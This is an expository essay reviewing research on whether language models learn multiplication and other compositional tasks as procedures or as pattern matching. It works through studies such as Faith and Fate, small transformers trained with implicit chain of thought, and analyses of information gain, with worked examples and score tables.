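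Fine-tuning on worked solutions can make a model less accurate. Balter and colleagues trained small add-on modules for two Qwen models on about 1,000 worked examples each, using three multiplication methods. For the smaller model, this turned 113 right answers into wrong ones and only one wrong answer into a right one, out of 432 comparisons. For the larger model, the counts were 117 and four. A module trained to imitate only the style of the working, not a particular method, also lowered accuracy. These results don't apply directly to GPT-3, which was fine-tuned on far more examples and reached near-perfect accuracy on the trained sizes. But they do mean that a poor result after fine-tuning on one written format may underestimate what the model could do before.

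The remaining factor is sampling. As explained earlier, the settings in *Faith and Fate* allowed a wrong digit only where the right one had a probability below 0.7. Suppose a long scratchpad has ten such digits, each with a probability of 0.6 for the right digit and 0.3 for a wrong one. The program then picks the right digit two times out of three, so the chance of getting all ten right is under 2%. Always taking the most probable token would have got all ten right. Sampling can therefore turn a moderate loss of confidence into near-total failure. But it cannot cause the loss of confidence, since the same settings gave near-perfect results on familiar sizes. Bolton and colleagues always took the most probable token, and their models still failed.

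None of these explanations is established for GPT-3, and the position and format explanations would be hard to test now that the model is no longer current. Even so, they weaken the inference that the models lacked the rules for single steps. The 2023 results do not show that, though they do show that fine-tuning did not produce a method that worked on larger problems.

### A small transformer that learned to multiply

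A stronger test would compare the inner workings of a network that succeeds with those of one that fails. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) did this with transformers of only two layers and four attention heads (the components that copy information from one position in the text to another). They trained these models from scratch on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers.

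One network was trained only on questions and answers. It reached about 1% accuracy, and neither longer training nor using a twelve-layer network helped. The other network learned by implicit chain of thought, a method that gradually removes the working from the training examples. For 12 × 34, the full working gives the partial products 48 and 360 and their sum, 408. After each pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the question and answer remained. The trained network answered all 1,000 new problems correctly without writing any steps.

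To see what it had to learn, number the digits from the right, so that a₀ and b₀ are the ones digits of the two factors. Column k of the product collects every one-digit product whose positions add up to k:

s_k = sum of a_i × b_j over all i + j = k.

Adding the carry from the previous column, r_{k−1}, gives the running sum

ĉ_k = s_k + r_{k−1}.

The last digit of ĉ_k goes into the answer, and the rest is carried to the next column. For 12 × 34, column 0 is 2 × 4 = 8, so the answer ends in 8. Column 1 is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, which gives a 0 and a carry of 1. Column 2 is 1 × 3 plus the carry of 1, or 4, so the answer is 408. With four-digit factors, column 3 adds four products and depends on six others through the carry.

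Bai and colleagues found signs that the successful network computes something like this. They replaced one digit of the question at a time and measured how the scores for each digit of the answer changed. Replacing an input digit that matters for a middle digit of the answer changed that middle digit's scores in the successful network, but not always in the other network. They also fitted a linear probe, a linear formula that estimates ĉ_k from the network's internal values, and its estimates were much more accurate for the successful network.

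The third sign was the pattern of attention. In the first layer, each head attends to one digit from each factor and stores information about their product at the current position in the text. The third digit from the right, for example, depends on a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, as well as the products that determine the carry. The network stores a₂b₀ at the position of b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂ at the position of b₂, and two of the products for the carry at the position of the answer's first digit, which is its ones digit. To compute the third digit, the second-layer heads attend to exactly these positions. Bai and colleagues call this caching and retrieving. It is less clear how the network includes the remaining product, a₀b₀.

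The network seems much more likely to be following a procedure than recalling stored answers. The training data covered about 0.1% of the 81 million possible problems, so it can't have memorised whole products. Memorisation of larger pieces of the working is harder to rule out from accuracy alone, because the working contained products of a four-digit number and a single digit, and most of the roughly 90,000 possible ones would have occurred at least once. The attention heads pick out individual pairs of digits, which counts against this explanation. Altering a stored product to see whether the answer changed accordingly would have given more direct evidence, but Bai and colleagues did not do this.

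Bai and colleagues also examined how the standard network fails. It quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost digit, and later the third from the right. It never learned the four in between, although training kept adjusting the network to reduce its errors on them. They describe this as a local optimum, a state that no small adjustment improves, even though a much better solution exists.

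Bai and colleagues tested this diagnosis by adding a second training objective. At each digit of the answer, two of the second-layer heads were trained to predict the running sum ĉ_k, with a penalty on the squared error. With this addition, the same small network reached 99% accuracy without any written working in its training data. It learned the outer digits first and then worked inwards. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy is specific to multiplication, and it gives the network the quantity it had failed to discover. But it shows that a network of this size could represent a solution to this task, so the obstacle was in the training.

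That supports Dziri and colleagues' claim that training on questions and answers does not reliably teach a model the procedure, but it counts against their broader suggestion that transformers have an inherent limitation here. Bai and colleagues are too quick to say that scaling does not help, since they cite a 2023 experiment in which a fine-tuned model with two billion parameters reached 95%.

The successful network also shows a gap in the argument from larger problems. Bai and colleagues trained and tested it only on four-digit factors. Its attention heads select digits by their position in a question of fixed length, so there is little reason to expect it to multiply five-digit factors correctly. If it failed there, we would conclude from the argument that it had not learned the procedure. But it would have learned a procedure for four-digit numbers, which is more than a collection of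 stored answers and less than what the pupil knows.

### Does the difficulty come from writing numbers in a row?

Bai and colleagues argue that multiplication is hard because each middle digit of the product depends on input digits scattered across the text. Wei (2026) objects in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that these long-range dependencies come from writing numbers in a row and reading them with a transformer. When long multiplication is written out on paper, each step involves only neighbouring digits.

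Wei lays out the multiplication of two binary numbers as a grid, where cell (i, j) holds the product of digit i of one number and digit j of the other. At every step, all values move one cell diagonally towards the first column, which adds the values that reach it and passes carries to the next row. Each cell's update depends only on its immediate neighbours. A network with 321 parameters learned this rule from numbers of two to six bits. Applied repeatedly, the network multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 bits, more than 1,200 decimal digits, without an error in any test.

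The task was much easier than the one GPT-3 faced. The grid already contains every one-digit product before the network starts, so only the adding and carrying remain. The network was trained on single steps, with the correct next grid provided for each, and its design forces it to apply the same local rule everywhere. The experiment covered only binary numbers. Wei expects that decimal multiplication would need a more elaborate encoding but would still be local.

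Transformers failed on the same grid, which complicates the claim that the row of digits is to blame. They predicted single steps perfectly in training, but when Wei applied them repeatedly to larger grids, accuracy fell to zero. Wei's explanation is that attention spreads over all the cells, so a pattern learned on a small grid breaks down on a large one. Wei accordingly blames the combination of layout and architecture, not the layout alone. (These transformers also read the grid as a flattened sequence, so the row had not entirely gone.)

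The transformers' failure matters more to the argument from larger problems than the small network's success. The transformers performed the step correctly at familiar sizes but not at unfamiliar ones. By the standard applied to a pupil, they never learned the rule, because what they learned stopped working on a bigger grid. Even so, they would need a different way of attending to the digits, and more knowledge of multiplication would not help.

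When the problem size is fixed, ordinary transformers can multiply very accurately without a grid. Wei cites a 2024 experiment by Qiu and colleagues that raised accuracy on five-digit by five-digit products from 0% to 99.9% by combining measures such as reversing the order of the answer's digits, adding layers and training on shorter problems first.

### Scores since 2023

Newer models fail at larger problem sizes. In AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024), the computer scientist Yuntian Deng, who co-wrote the paper by Bai and colleagues, reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 struggled with numbers of more than nine digits. GPT-4o, which does not write out long reasoning before it answers, already struggled with four-digit numbers.

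Balter and colleagues published the most systematic recent figures in April 2026. They fitted a curve to each model's accuracy as a function of arithmetic load. Multiplying two n-digit numbers without zeros has a load of 4n², so the curves can be used to estimate accuracy for numbers of a given length. The percentages below are calculated from the published curves for problems typed in digits, and are approximate because load explains only part of the variation.

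| Model | Load at 50% accuracy | 3 × 3 digits | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53 | 91% | 18% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69 | 99% | 68% | 0.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 70 | 98% | 67% | 3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74 | 97% | 72% | 8% |

Like GPT-4's accuracy in 2023, these curves fall much more steeply than they would if errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate. If errors did behave that way and the number of operations grew in proportion to the load, GPT-5.4's accuracy on three-digit numbers would imply nearly 99% accuracy on five-digit numbers.

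Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, made no mistakes up to a load of 100, which corresponds to five-digit factors, and began to fail only at around 360, with problems such as 1,632,178,320 × 5,683,473,970. It also wrote at least ten times as many tokens as the other models and took over an hour for a set of problems that they finished in minutes. It probably worked the problems out and perhaps checked them, while the others mostly did not. If so, the steep curves describe models that skip most of the procedure, and are little evidence of how well those models would execute it.

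*LLM Mental Math*, an informal check by the programmer sanand0 (2025), points to the same conclusion. In an update of 15 June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 solved all seven test problems, with factors of up to nine digits, in all five attempts. However, the problems never change, and the hardest, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, may well appear in training data. The published summary also does not state whether the models could use a calculator, a possibility that Bai and colleagues raise about recent commercial models. The comparison with May 2025, when no model solved the nine-digit problem, is unreliable because the earlier run checked answers against a value that JavaScript had rounded, and so may have marked correct answers wrong.

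The models did not always use the school method. In the 2025 run, OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote 8,901,234 as 9,000,000 − 98,766 to make the multiplication easier.

For the best current models, the second premise no longer holds at the problem sizes where the accuracy of 2023 models collapsed. This does not prove that the current models extend a rule beyond their training data, because their developers do not publish which problem sizes that data contained. But a model that reliably multiplied random nine-digit numbers without a calculator could not be recalling whole answers, because there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of nine-digit numbers.

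In *ZebraLogic*, Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), three of whom had also worked on *Faith and Fate*, tested models on 1,000 logic grid puzzles of varying size. Here too, accuracy fell sharply as the puzzles became more complex. Neither larger models nor more computation when answering removed the effect, which the paper calls the "curse of complexity".

Later models score much higher on the same benchmark. LLM Stats' *ZebraLogic* leaderboard, which gives no date for its figures, lists 97.3% for Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking, 95.5% for LongCat-Flash-Thinking and 95.0% for Qwen3-235B-Instruct-2507, all from 2025. Such leaderboards usually repeat the developers' own numbers, so these figures deserve some caution. They are also averages over all puzzle sizes. A score of 97.3% means 27 wrong answers out of 1,000, and if most of them were on the largest puzzles, accuracy there could still be far lower.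 Developers can also generate any number of similar puzzles for training, and if they included large ones, the benchmark's largest puzzles would no longer be larger than those trained on.

Researchers have paid much less attention to the dynamic programming task. No one seems to have published scores for current models on choosing non-adjacent numbers, so the only evidence on longer lists is still the 2023 finding that GPT-3's accuracy collapsed.

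## Whether success depends on partial computations seen in training

Dziri and colleagues generated all the examples used to fine-tune GPT-3, so they could count how often each partial computation in a test problem appeared in those examples. If GPT-3 worked by subgraph matching, it should succeed on problems whose partial computations appeared in its fine-tuning data.

### Counting identical computations

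For each node in a solution's computation graph, Dziri and colleagues take the full computation (the node and every earlier node it depends on) and search the graphs of all training problems for exact matches, with the same values joined by the same operations. They average the number of matches over all full computations of the same depth, separately for test problems with right and wrong final answers.

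One of the 810 products of a two-digit and a one-digit number is 49 × 7. In the ones place, 9 × 7 = 63, so the solver writes 3 and carries 6. Nine of the 810 products contain this step (19 × 7, 29 × 7, and so on up to 99 × 7). In the tens place, the solver adds the carried 6 to 4 × 7. This step depends on all three digits, so it occurs only in 49 × 7. If 49 × 7 is a test problem, and therefore absent from the training data, only eight of the remaining products contain the ones-place step and none contain the tens-place step.

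Larger training problems fill some of these gaps. The working for 149 × 7, 249 × 7 and so on up to 949 × 7 begins with the same two steps. The scratchpads in GPT-3's training data covered problems up to three digits by two digits, so they could contain nearly all the working for a two-digit product that was not in the training data.

In the task of choosing non-adjacent numbers, dp_i depends on every number from position i to the end of the list. For [3, 2, 1, 5, 2], the table shows how many of the 161,051 possible five-number lists share each full computation.

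| Value | Numbers it depends on | Lists with the same full computation |
|---|---|---|
| dp₅ = 2 | 2 | 14,641 |
| dp₄ = 5 | 5, 2 | 1,331 |
| dp₃ = 5 | 1, 5, 2 | 121 |
| dp₂ = 7 | 2, 1, 5, 2 | 11 |
| dp₁ = 8 | 3, 2, 1, 5, 2 | 1 |

Dziri and colleagues report the comparison for multiplication and for non-adjacent numbers, but not for the puzzle. On both tasks, the full computations in correctly answered problems had, on average, occurred clearly more often in training than those in wrongly answered ones. Both averages fell towards zero at large depths, because no test problem was in the training data. The main text does not quantify the gap.

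Dziri and colleagues infer that pattern matching, rather than a general ability to reason, "may be the cause behind correct model outputs". Dziri's later summary is less cautious and links success heavily to having seen large parts of the required graph in training. Gallagher reads the result as showing that models solved the subproblems that were more frequent in training. The count does not show that, because it groups whole problems by whether their final answers were correct and does not record whether the model got the frequent steps right.

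The argument from this gap to subgraph matching needs three premises:

1. The computations needed for the correctly answered problems were more common in training than those needed for the wrongly answered ones.
2. A model that executes the procedure would do equally well on common and rare computations.
3. Common computations are not easier for some other reason.

### Needed steps or written steps

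It is unclear whether the count measures what the first premise requires. Dziri and colleagues introduce it as a count of the partial computations needed to solve a problem, but their formal definition takes the nodes from the graph that the model wrote, including any mistakes.

This matters because a program generated the training graphs, and their values are all correct. If GPT-3 writes 9 × 7 = 54, no training graph contains a match for that step, or for any later value that depends on it. Suppose that every correctly computed piece at some depth has 1,000 matches, and that in wrongly answered problems a quarter of the pieces at that depth contain a mistake. The averages are then 1,000 for right answers and 750 for wrong ones, even though all the needed computations were equally common. On this reading, part of the gap is built into the measurement. (Not every mistake has this effect. A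 model that misreads 9 as 8 and correctly writes 8 × 7 = 56 has written a step that does occur in training.)

That is an inference from the paper's wording. The code that Dziri and colleagues released should show which graph they used.

The training data gives another reason to doubt the measurement. For non-adjacent numbers, Dziri and colleagues trained on every list of up to five numbers except a random 20%. Any list of five therefore gives the same column of counts as the table above, apart from chance differences in what they held out and a few symmetric cases. The graphs for lists of five also have the same shape. If the count covers needed computations, the lists of five that the model got right and those it got wrong should have almost the same average at every depth, but Dziri and colleagues found a gap on this task.

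Wrong values in the model's own graphs would explain the result, and a mixture of problem sizes might too. GPT-3 failed mainly on sizes larger than those it trained on, so a test set with both would put mostly small problems in one group and mostly large ones in the other. The description of the count does not list the sizes included. Comparing pieces of equal depth would not fully correct for size, because short and long lists can have different kinds of nodes at the same depth.

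Random variation in which examples were held out could also produce a real difference in exposure, but that difference is small for shallow pieces, which occur in hundreds or thousands of lists. Without a new count, it is hard to say how much of the reported gap would remain.

### Practice helps an executor too

The second premise is false for single steps, because even the pupil who executes the procedure does better on products she has practised more. Razeghi and colleagues had already found that models do better on numerical problems whose terms appear more often in the training data. Dziri and colleagues cite this result and want to make it more rigorous by counting subgraphs.

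Counting larger pieces should help, since their frequency matters only to a solver that stores multi-step pieces. But a large piece can never be more common than its parts, because every occurrence of it contains them. If a model often fails on problems that contain a rare one-step fact, the larger pieces built on that fact will also be rare, so a gap at depth four may come from a gap at depth one.

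A better comparison would hold the immediate step fixed and vary the work before it. For example, 49 × 7 and 486 × 7 both include the step 28 + 6 = 34. In 49 × 7, the 6 is carried from 9 × 7 = 63. In 486 × 7, it is carried from 8 × 7 + 4 = 60, where the 4 is carried from 6 × 7 = 42. A researcher could look for steps with the same operands but different earlier working, and test whether accuracy on them still rises with the frequency of the full history in training. Accuracy should be lower for rare histories if the solver depends on stored multi-step pieces, but not if it executes each step from the operands alone.

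The count also covers only the fine-tuning data. OpenAI had already trained GPT-3 on a large body of general text, whose contents it did not publish, so a computation that was rare in fine-tuning may have been common in the earlier training. This is unlikely to matter for the dp values of a particular list, but it could matter for short multiplications, which appear in many kinds of text.

### Common steps can be easier steps

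Difficulty can also produce a gap. Because the multiplication data were close to exhaustive, how often a full computation appears within one problem size depends mainly on how many digits it involves and their positions, not on which digits they are. For example, 9 × 7 and 2 × 3 occur equally often in the ones place of the 810 products. Pieces that depend on fewer digits are more common and usually take less work.

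Carrying shows how this could happen. In 43 × 2, the ones place gives 6 with nothing to carry, and the tens place gives 4 × 2 = 8. If the graph leaves out the empty carry, the full computation of this 8 contains only 4, 2 and 8, so it occurs in five of the 810 products, from 40 × 2 to 44 × 2. In 47 × 2, the carry from 14 makes the tens place 8 + 1 = 9. The full computation of this 9 depends on all three digits, so it occurs in only one of the 810 products. The scratchpad for 35 × 90 does leave out empty carries, as the line for 3 × 0 has no addition. Zeros in the second factor have the same effect because they never lead to a carry.

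Someone who multiplies step by step but sometimes forgets to add the carry would get 43 × 2 right more often than 47 × 2. Her correct answers would contain subgraphs that are more common in training than those in her wrong answers, even though she had matched nothing larger than a single product.

The random hold-out can help separate the effect of exposure from that of difficulty. For any held-out list of five numbers, ten other lists of five share its last four numbers, and on average about eight of those ten were in the training data. By chance, the count is only six for some held-out lists and ten for others. This variation is unrelated to how hard a list is, so if accuracy rose with the count, exposure would be the likely cause. The test would need many lists, because GPT-3 made few mistakes at this length.

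Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that they could only establish a correlation between a model's output and the text before it. They had no access to the model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing text, so they could not see which earlier tokens it used. Activations would help show whether GPT-3 got 34 from the written 28 and 6 or from the digits in the question, but not which training examples taught it to do so. Testing that would require removing the suspected examples, retraining the model and comparing the results.

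### Correct answers with new final steps

GPT-3's results on the non-adjacent numbers task count against the strictest form of subgraph matching. Every choice in this task depends on the whole list. The choice at position 1 depends on dp₁, which depends on all the numbers, and each later choice depends on whether the solver took the number before it. For a held-out list of five, none of these choices has an identical full computation in the training data. GPT-3 still got almost all such lists right, so it can't have made the choices by reproducing stored full computations.

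GPT-3 may have used near matches, since most of the lists that differ from a held-out one in a single position were in the training data, or it may have computed each line from the lines above it. The line dp₂ = max(5, 2 + 5, 0) = 7 requires only three numbers: the two dp values already written and the list element. In lists of up to five elements, each dp value ranges from 0 to 10 and the element takes one of eleven values, so there are at most 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 different lines of this kind. The training examples with five-element lists contained nearly 390,000 such lines. Almost every line that GPT-3 had to write was therefore familiar from training, although the sequence of lines before it could be new.

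GPT-3 therefore seems more like the pupil who has memorized her times table than a solver that has memorized whole answers. We also can't tell from its success on these lists whether it recalled a line by its operands or worked it out, since both would give the same result.

Longer lists would separate the two if GPT-3 had learned only from the fine-tuning data. A list of ten can have a sum as high as 25, so its lines can contain values above 10 that no training line used as an operand. But sums such as 14 + 3 almost certainly appeared in GPT-3's general training. Missing arithmetic facts are therefore a poor explanation for its failure on longer lists, and a missing rule for continuing the procedure is a better one.

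### Interchangeable fragments instead of identical ones

Chang and colleagues avoid several of these problems by removing arithmetic. Their definition of pattern matching depends on the number of shared contexts in which two fragments gave the same result, not on how often a computation occurred.

In their basic task, the input is three symbols, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the output is

t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃).

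Both f₁ and f₂ are random lookup tables over 50 symbols. The training examples include the inputs and the final output, but not the intermediate result b = f₁(x₁, x₂). Chang and colleagues marked a random 70% of the entries in each table as available for training. They drew the training examples from the approximately 61,000 inputs that use only available entries. They tested on 2,000 new combinations of available entries and 2,000 inputs that needed at least one withheld entry.

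The new combinations are in-distribution by the usual definition, because every step they need appears in training. Coverage is stricter because it also requires a chain of swaps back to a training example, with each swap supported by at least k shared contexts. With 5,000 training examples, every new combination had such a chain when k = 1, so a perfect pattern matcher that accepted a single shared context as evidence would have scored 100%.

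GPT-2 needed more evidence. Chang and colleagues trained it on 10,000 examples for 50,000 passes and sorted the test inputs by the largest k at which they were still covered. Accuracy rose later for inputs with a lower k, meaning weaker evidence. Small numbers or missing carries, which confound the count for multiplication, cannot explain this result because the tables were random. The effect of evidence is still hard to separate from that of exposure, since two fragments can share many contexts only if both occur often.

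A rough calculation shows why evidence is scarce. Each hidden result b goes with about 35 available values of x₃. With 10,000 of the 61,000 inputs in training, each input has about a 0.16 chance of being included. Two pairs (x₁, x₂) that lead to the same b therefore share an average of about 35 × 0.16², or roughly 0.9, contexts. With 20,000 examples, the average is about 3.7. Doubling the data roughly quadruples this average, which fits the sharp change Chang and colleagues observed when GPT-2 went from failure to complete success on new combinations at around 20,000 examples.

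The same reasoning gives the amount of data needed for larger sets of symbols. Let n be the number of symbols and N the number of training examples, and ignore constant factors. There are n³ inputs, and two pairs with the same hidden result can share up to n contexts. The expected number of shared contexts is

λ = n × (N/n³)² = N²/n⁵.

Each pair has about n others with the same hidden result. When λ is small, the chance that a given one of them shares at least k contexts with it is roughly λᵏ. For a pair to have at least one such partner, n × λᵏ must be about 1 or more, which gives

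N ≥ n^(2.5 − 0.5/k).

Chang and colleagues prove a bound with this exponent, up to logarithmic factors. When k = 2, the exponent is 2.25. In their experiments, the data GPT-2 needed grew with an exponent of 2.26, so twice as many symbols required nearly five times as many examples. The exponent stayed about the same for models from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and it was also within the predicted range for Mamba, which is not a transformer. This suggests that the limits of pattern matching come largely from the data. If so, they are not specific to transformers, and a larger network of the same kind would not remove them.

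The networks also make matching harder to distinguish from execution. After successful training, inputs with the same hidden result b had similar activations at one point in the network, although b never appeared in the training data. The more evidence there was for swapping two fragments, the more tightly their activations clustered. Chang and colleagues used causal tracing, which tests how internal values affect the output, to confirm that the network relied on these clusters. So a learner that counts as a pattern matcher can form a stand-in for the intermediate value and use it in the next step. This is close to what an executor does on covered inputs. The learner differs from an executor on inputs that no chain of swaps can reach, where accuracy stayed at chance.

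### When a value is used twice

Swapping works less well if part of a fragment is needed again later. Chang and colleagues built a version of the task in which x₂ enters both the first table and the second. Two pairs with the same hidden result are then interchangeable only if they also have the same x₂. Chang and colleagues call this path ambiguity.

GPT-2 failed to master this version even with 50,000 training examples, most of the roughly 61,000 available inputs. After 36,000 passes through the data, it reached 96% on new combinations, but its activations clustered by b and x₂ together, without a common representation of b. In effect, it had learned the second step separately for each value of x₂.

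Long multiplication has the same structure, because each digit of the second factor multiplies every digit of the first. In the ones place, 5 × 2 = 10 and 4 × 3 = 12 both lead to a carry of 1. But a solver can't exchange "5 and 2" for "4 and 3", since the next step multiplies the tens digit by 2 in one case and by 3 in the other. Examples can show that 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 are interchangeable for carrying when the multiplier is 2, but no swap connects this with a multiplier of 3. A learner limited to swaps would have to learn the effect of a carry of 1 separately for each multiplier, while an executor has one rule for adding carries. This extends the account of Chang and colleagues, who did not test multiplication.

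Writing down intermediate results helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. When Chang and colleagues trained models to write the intermediate result b before the final output, the models needed less data. The exponent for a three-step task fell from 2.58 to 1.76, and tasks with two, three and five steps had nearly the same exponent. Chang and colleagues' explanation is that writing turns a task with several steps into a series of one-step tasks. This fits the results for lists of non-adjacent numbers, where each line of the scratchpad had familiar operands even if its full computation was new.

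On the version with path ambiguity, models that wrote b still did not reach perfect accuracy with training that was sufficient for the basic task. Their activations depended partly on x₂ even at the position of b in the text. The model's representation of a written value may therefore depend on how the model reached it, so two occurrences of the same number may affect the next step differently, which would not happen in an executor.

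### Beyond coverage

A learner has more to work with in arithmetic than in swaps, because it can use general properties of an operation and reuse the operation in other columns. Chang and colleagues deliberately excluded both by using random tables and a different table for each step. They criticise earlier behavioural experiments because tasks with such regularities, of which multiplication is a clear example, mix several sources of success.

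Their definition also requires inputs of fixed length. A swap replaces some symbols with an equal number of others, so no chain of swaps turns a list of five into a list of six. A pure matcher in this sense should therefore fail on longer lists, but such failure is equally compatible with a procedure tied to one length, like the one Bai and colleagues' small network appears to have learned for four-digit factors.

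The two accounts define matching differently when a learner reuses an operation in a new position. Suppose a model has often seen 9 × 7 in the ones place during training, but never in the tens place. Dziri and colleagues count a match from anywhere in a training graph, so the product 63 counts as seen. Chang and colleagues do not treat evidence about one position as evidence about another, so a correct answer in the tens place would be reuse that goes beyond matching. The same answer could therefore make a model a subgraph matcher by one definition but not by the other.

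Withholding a product such as 9 × 7 from the tens column throughout training would be more informative than another frequency count. If the model then failed on that product in the tens column but handled it elsewhere, it would have stored the step together with its position. If it succeeded, a researcher could test how large a piece it can reuse by withholding a two-step combination, such as multiplying by 7 and adding a carry of 6, from one column while keeping the single steps common in every column. A model that executes the algorithm should handle the combination wherever it appears.

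## Parts of an answer that can be predicted without the working

Wrong products are often right at both ends. *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023) reproduces a conversation in which GPT-4 multiplied 1405 by 1421 and wrote 1996025. The product is 1996505, so only two of the seven digits are wrong. *Solving the multiplication problem of a large language model system* (2023) lists answers to a much larger problem, 99,410,597 × 89,687,949:

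| | Answer |
|---|---|
| Correct product | 8,915,932,553,795,553 |
| GPT-4 | 8,915,266,105,078,453 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8,924,255,330,672,453 |

GPT-4 got the first four and the last two digits right, and GPT-3.5 the first two and the last two.

Dziri and colleagues attribute such partial successes to surface patterns. They use a measure called relative information gain to predict which parts of an answer a model can get from these patterns.

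### Relative information gain

Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain a value is: it is 0 for a value that is certain and log₂ 10, or about 3.322, for a digit that could equally well be any of the ten. Let Y be one part of the answer and X one or more parts of the question. H(Y) is the entropy of Y, and H(Y|X) is the average entropy that remains once X is known. Then

RelativeIG(Y, X) = (H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y).

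The result is 0 if X says nothing about Y and 1 if X settles it.

The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, which form 100 equally likely pairs. Of these pairs, 27 give a product ending in 0 and nine give one ending in 5. The endings 2, 4, 6 and 8 come from twelve pairs each, and 1, 3, 7 and 9 from four each. The entropy of this distribution is about 3.034 bits.

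Suppose the last digit of one factor is known.

| Known last digit | Possible last digits of the product | Remaining entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 or 5 | 1 |
| 2, 4, 6 or 8 | the five even digits | 2.322 |
| 1, 3, 7 or 9 | all ten digits | 3.322 |

The possibilities within each row are equally likely. The remaining entropy, averaged over the ten possible values of the known digit, is 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 2.322 + 0.4 × 3.322, or about 2.358 bits. The relative gain is therefore (3.034 − 2.358) / 3.034 = 0.223. Knowing both last digits leaves no uncertainty, so the gain is 1.

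The tens digit of the product is much harder to predict from the last digits of the two factors. They give a relative gain of only about 0.10, because the product's tens digit also depends on the tens digits of both factors.

### The first digit of a product

Knowing the leading digit of one factor gives a gain of about 0.20 for the first digit of the product, and knowing the leading digits of both gives about 0.79. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that the product's first digit has an entropy of 2.898 bits for two-digit factors. A gain of 0.79 removes 79% of that entropy and leaves about 0.6 bits, roughly the uncertainty of a choice between two digits when one has an 85% chance.

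If two-digit factors begin with 3 and 9, for example, their product lies between 30 × 90 = 2700 and 39 × 99 = 3861, so it begins with 2 or 3. Of the 100 possible products, 78 begin with 3. A solver that always gave 3 as the first digit would be right 78% of the time without multiplying anything.

Dziri and colleagues add a leading zero to products where necessary, so that two n-digit factors always give 2n digits. About one product in six needs this zero. In 1405 × 1421 = 01996505, the two leading 1s guarantee that the padded product begins with 0, but not that the next digit is 1. For the second digit of the padded product, the gain from both leading digits is only about 0.09. The figure of 0.79 therefore partly measures how well the leading digits predict the length of the answer, and it overstates how well they predict the first digit that a model writes.

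### The first choice in a list

In the task of choosing non-adjacent numbers from a list, the first number gives a relative information gain of about 0.69 for whether to take it. The last number gives about 0.61 for its own choice, and the numbers in between give roughly 0.44 to 0.53. The first three numbers together give about 0.97 for the first choice.

The rules of the task explain why the start of the list is so informative. A negative first number should never be taken, because it lowers the sum. A first number that is zero or more and at least as large as the second should always be taken, because any selection that includes the second number could include the first instead without lowering the sum or blocking any later number. A tie goes to the earlier number. In [3, 2, 1, 5, 2], the first two numbers are enough to show that the 3 belongs in the answer. For lists of three or more numbers,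 these two rules settle the first choice for 106 of the 121 possible opening pairs, or 88%.

The procedure, by contrast, has to work backwards through the whole list before it can make the first choice.

### How the predictions compared with the models' answers

Dziri and colleagues checked for the predicted multiplication patterns in answers from GPT-4, ChatGPT and GPT-3, given either no solved examples or five, and from GPT-3 fine-tuned on scratchpads. They report that the models had learned these patterns in every setting, with and without scratchpads. The models also often got the order of magnitude and the number of trailing zeros right, but their accuracy on whole answers was much lower and often near zero.

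That last comparison is weak evidence, because a whole answer can never be right more often than its first digit. The ranking of the parts is stronger evidence. On the list task, GPT-3 got the first choice right more often than any other, both with examples in its prompt and after fine-tuning, in each case without scratchpads. GPT-4, prompted with five scratchpad examples, made all the choices with high accuracy, and its first and last choices were consistently among the most accurate. Dziri and colleagues could not check the last choice for GPT-3, because its output was often too short.

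The ranking is also easier to trust than the exact percentages. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) found in *Can We Count on LLMs?* that rewording a question about a list of twenty items raised GPT-4's counting accuracy from 48.2% to 76.2%.

By relative information gain, the last digit of a product should be easier to predict than the first, because the last digits of the two factors determine it completely. Not every model follows this ranking. In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024) tested Llama 2 and Mistral, which had to answer without working after two solved examples. On products of two five-digit numbers, Mistral gave the correct first digit an average probability of 0.99 but the correct last digit only 0.22. For the larger Llama 2 model, the figures were 0.86 and 0.13. Each is an average over only ten problems, but the pattern held for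 other lengths too.

Some of the errors may have come from ending the number in the wrong place. On 592 × 392, both Llama 2 models most often stopped before writing the sixth and last digit. When Gambardella and colleagues supplied all the earlier digits of the answer, Mistral's probability for the correct last digit on the five-digit problems rose from 0.22 to 0.55. The last digit doesn't depend arithmetically on the earlier ones, but they did affect the model's output. Relative information gain shows that a short route to a digit exists, but not whether a model takes it.

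### Why an executor would also get the ends right

Dziri and colleagues infer that a model maps a few input features directly to the predictable parts of the answer, which creates a false impression of reasoning. For the last digit, this supposed shortcut is the same as the first step of long multiplication, which is to multiply the two last digits and write down the last digit of the result. A solver that carries out long multiplication should therefore also do well on the last digit, because it has had only one chance to make a mistake.

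An executor that makes occasional mistakes should also do well on the first digit. Multiplying two four-digit numbers requires sixteen one-digit products. A wrong product changes the digit in its own column and often the next one to the left, but rarely any further. Only one of the sixteen products can easily change the first digit of the answer, while seven can easily change each of the two middle digits. The table shows a rough estimate for an executor that gets each one-digit product wrong 20% of the time, independently, and makes no other mistakes.

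| Digit, counted from the right | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products that can easily spoil it | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Chance that none of them is wrong | 80% | 51% | 33% | 21% | 21% | 33% | 51% | 80% |

This executor would get all sixteen products right less than 3% of the time. We would therefore expect either kind of solver to have good accuracy at both ends of the answer but near-zero accuracy on whole answers.

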